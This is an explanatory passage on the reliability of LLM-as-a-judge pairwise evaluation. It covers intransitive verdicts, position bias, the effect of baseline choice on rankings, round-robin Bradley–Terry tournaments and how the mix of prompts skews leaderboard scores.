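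GPT-4 Turbo's violations were most common when all three models were close in quality, and the soft measure showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo's violations hardly depended on the quality gap, perhaps because it couldn't detect the gap.

Position bias accounts for many of GPT-4 Turbo's violations. When it compared the three close models, it picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had a violation. The other 588 instructions had 67 violations. But verdicts also flip more often when outputs are close, so chance or conflicting criteria may have caused some of the 67.

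Better consistency between orders doesn't guarantee fewer violations. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote its reasons before choosing, the number of fully consistent instructions rose from 217 to 301, but violations rose from 68 to 153 and full circles from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist for each instruction only reduced violations from 68 to 64. Xu and colleagues suspect that writing reasons brings out the judge's own criteria, which may not produce a consistent order.

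### Triples that survive an order swap

Zarei and colleagues found very few circles in their study of news summaries. They had four summaries of each of 200 articles, which makes 800 triples. They checked a triple only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of the checked triples were circular, and four of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout had no circles.

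Only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples passed this filter. It removes circles caused by position bias, but it also tends to remove triples with closely matched summaries, on which judges flip most and circles are most likely. The remaining verdicts contain far fewer circles than coin tosses, which would produce them in 25% of triples, but this doesn't show that the full set of verdicts is nearly free of circles. The samples are also small. The 1.7% is 6 of 352 triples, and finding no circles among 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

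### Ties that don't add up

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judge models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They counted a pair as a tie if swapping the order of the two texts changed the winner. They found no cycles in which X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. The verdicts still contradicted one another in 4% to 29% of triples, nearly always because the judge tied X with Y and Y with Z but not X with Z.

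This kind of violation can be reasonable. Suppose three texts have qualities of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2, and the judge can detect only differences of at least 1. It will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but correctly prefer the third to the first.

A judge with many such violations can still produce a useful ranking. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same winner in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. A wrong verdict on two similar texts moves them only slightly in the ranking, while a wrong verdict on two very different texts distorts it more. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the most unequal pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. The correlation for violations of transitivity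 was weaker, at −0.61, and could have been due to chance.

Using probabilities instead of labels reduces the number of ties. In Wang, Song and colleagues' *TrustJudge* (2025), adding up the probabilities from both orders cut violations by Llama 3.1 70B from 15.2% to 4.4%. Part of this improvement is automatic, because with fewer ties there are fewer chances for them to contradict one another.

The problem can look small or large depending on the measure. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the percentage of single outputs, not triples, that belong to any loop of wins and ties, and a few ties can connect many outputs into one loop.

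| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zarei and colleagues | Circles among triples with consistent winners | 0–1.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Circles, without the tie rule | 0.2–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | All violations, with the tie rule | 4–23% |
| Brocai and Becker | All violations, with flipped pairs as ties | 4–29% |
| Yu and colleagues | Outputs in a loop of wins and ties | 68% |

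### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Averaging over many instructions removes most circles between whole models. Xu and colleagues found none among their 20 models when they used order swaps and repeated calls. With one call per pair in a random order, a circle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Even when the verdicts don't form a circle, the ranking can depend on the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%, so an evaluator who used Claude as the baseline would put GPT-4 Turbo four points ahead.

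Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of places. These measures are strict, since two nearly equal models trading places counts as two changes.

Some baselines also provide less information than others. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as baselines on Arena-Hard, a set of 750 difficult prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all pairs. With o3, the strongest model, as the baseline, the correlation was only 0.82. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those verdicts couldn't help rank the other models against one another.

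Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline of medium strength. They found that the choice of baseline affects how closely the results match human rankings about as much as the choice of judge does. Even a good baseline may not distinguish models of similar quality. They estimate that detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 prompts on which the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. Getting that many would take about 1,000 prompts in total with the best baseline and almost 1,400 with o3 as the baseline.

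### Comparing every model with every other

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and the evaluator fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. No single opponent then determines a model's place. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation:

| | One baseline | Every pair |
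|---|---|---|
| Without length control | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| With length control | 95.0% | 96.4% |

Correcting for length improved the match far more than the tournament did. The tournament's gain, from 95.0% to 96.4%, also depends heavily on one model. Spearman's correlation is based on squared differences in rank, and two-thirds of the net reduction in these came from Qwen1.5-72B, which moved from seventh to ninth place, closer to its Arena rank of eleventh.

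Twenty models form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions takes about 153,000 comparisons before any order swaps. Comparing each model with a single baseline takes about a tenth as many. With only three models, however, the two methods take the same number of comparisons if the baseline is not one of the three.

Adaptive matching reduces the number of comparisons needed for larger groups. In Xu and colleagues' version, the evaluator first compares a new model with a random opponent from the existing ranking. The evaluator then estimates the new model's score, compares it with the unused opponent whose score is closest, and repeats these steps until the new model has had about log₂(*M*) opponents, where *M* is the number of models already ranked. That is 5 opponents for 20 models and 10 for 1,000. The rankings matched Arena's almost as well as those from the full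 tournament.

Averaging results across a tournament doesn't resolve circles in the verdicts. Suppose X always beats Y, Y always beats Z, and Z always beats X, so all three have equal scores. If a developer enters an exact copy of Z, Y has two wins, Z and its copy each have one win and a tie, and X has one win. Y comes first and X last, although none of the original verdicts has changed. An evaluator who finds a stable circle could report the models as unranked, or state how much each criterion counts and judge the models again.

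### One score for many kinds of input

A model's score also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose X beats Y on 70% of coding requests but only 40% of requests for letters. If the inputs are split evenly between the two, X wins 55% overall. If only a fifth are coding requests, X wins 46%, and the ranking reverses. Good code and good letters are judged by different criteria, so the score measures average performance on that mix rather than a single underlying quality.

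This happens in Arena's data. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena's rankings vary substantially between categories of prompts, with sharp differences in mathematics and data processing.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating a separate ranking for each prompt. They trained a language model on Chatbot Arena votes to predict every model's Bradley–Terry score for a given prompt. They also built a router, which uses these predictions to choose which model should answer. The router ranked first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in January 2025, which suggests that the overall ranking had hidden useful differences between models.
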